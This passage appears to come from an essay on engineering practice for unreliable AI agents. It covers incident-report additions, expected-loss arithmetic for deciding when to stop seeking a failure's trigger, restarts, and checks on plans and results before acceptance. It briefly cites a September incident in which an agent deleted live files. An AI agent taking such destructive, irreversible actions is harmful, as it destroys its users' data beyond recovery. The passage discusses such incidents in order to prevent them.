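The earlier tianpan.co post suggests two additions to incident reports that make sense on either view. In the first, engineers list what they couldn't determine and what they will record next time, such as the provider's identifier for the exact system that answered. The second, "What We Changed Anyway", covers improvements that don't depend on knowing the cause, such as a fixed rule that blocks the bad output. The post warns that engineers who wait to find the cause before changing anything may wait forever.

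Engineers can decide when to stop looking for the trigger by comparing costs. The expected loss is

number of runs × failure rate × damage per failure.

Suppose a company runs an agent 10,000 times a month, and each failure costs $2,000. After 1,000 clean reruns the failure rate could still be 0.3%, which would mean 30 failures and a loss of $60,000 a month. Halving the rate would save $30,000, but it would take about 15,600 runs before the change and as many after it to show reliably that the rate had halved. If a backup reduced the damage to $50 per failure, the loss would fall to $1,500, and an engineer could check the backup by restoring it. (All the costs are invented.)

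It makes sense to limit the damage from a failure first, especially if it would be hard to undo. After that, looking for the trigger is worthwhile only if the answer could change what engineers do and they can do enough runs to find it. They can reasonably stop once the failures don't cluster around any recorded condition and more tests would cost more than the remaining loss.

Some measures work even when the failure hasn't been explained. Lee estimates that if the third of runs that had strayed furthest from the usual tools were restarted three quarters of the way through, their success rate would rise by 8.8 percentage points. Restarting resembles Tandem's retries, but it can't bring back files the agent has already deleted.

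Mandl and colleagues propose letting an agent's runs vary inside a controlled space and checking the result before accepting it. Engineers decide beforehand which properties to check, such as passing tests, security findings and which files changed. The result replaces the official version only if it meets these conditions, however the agent reached it. Irreversible actions need a check before they happen. In the September deletion, a check at the end would have come too late because the live files were already gone.

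Checks also have to be in the right place to make an agent more predictable. Mandl and colleagues cite experiments by Dhage in which restricting the choice of tools, or checking only the output, had mixed effects on repeatability. When the system also checked the agent's plan before any tool call, most configurations became fully repeatable. A repeatable plan can still be bad, so the rules used to check it matter too.

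Limiting the damage is not enough if the same cause could do harm elsewhere. A backup protects one project from a faulty server, but the server still sends bad answers to other customers. Engineers then have reason to keep looking for the standing conditions behind a failure, even after they have given up on finding what triggered it in a particular run.
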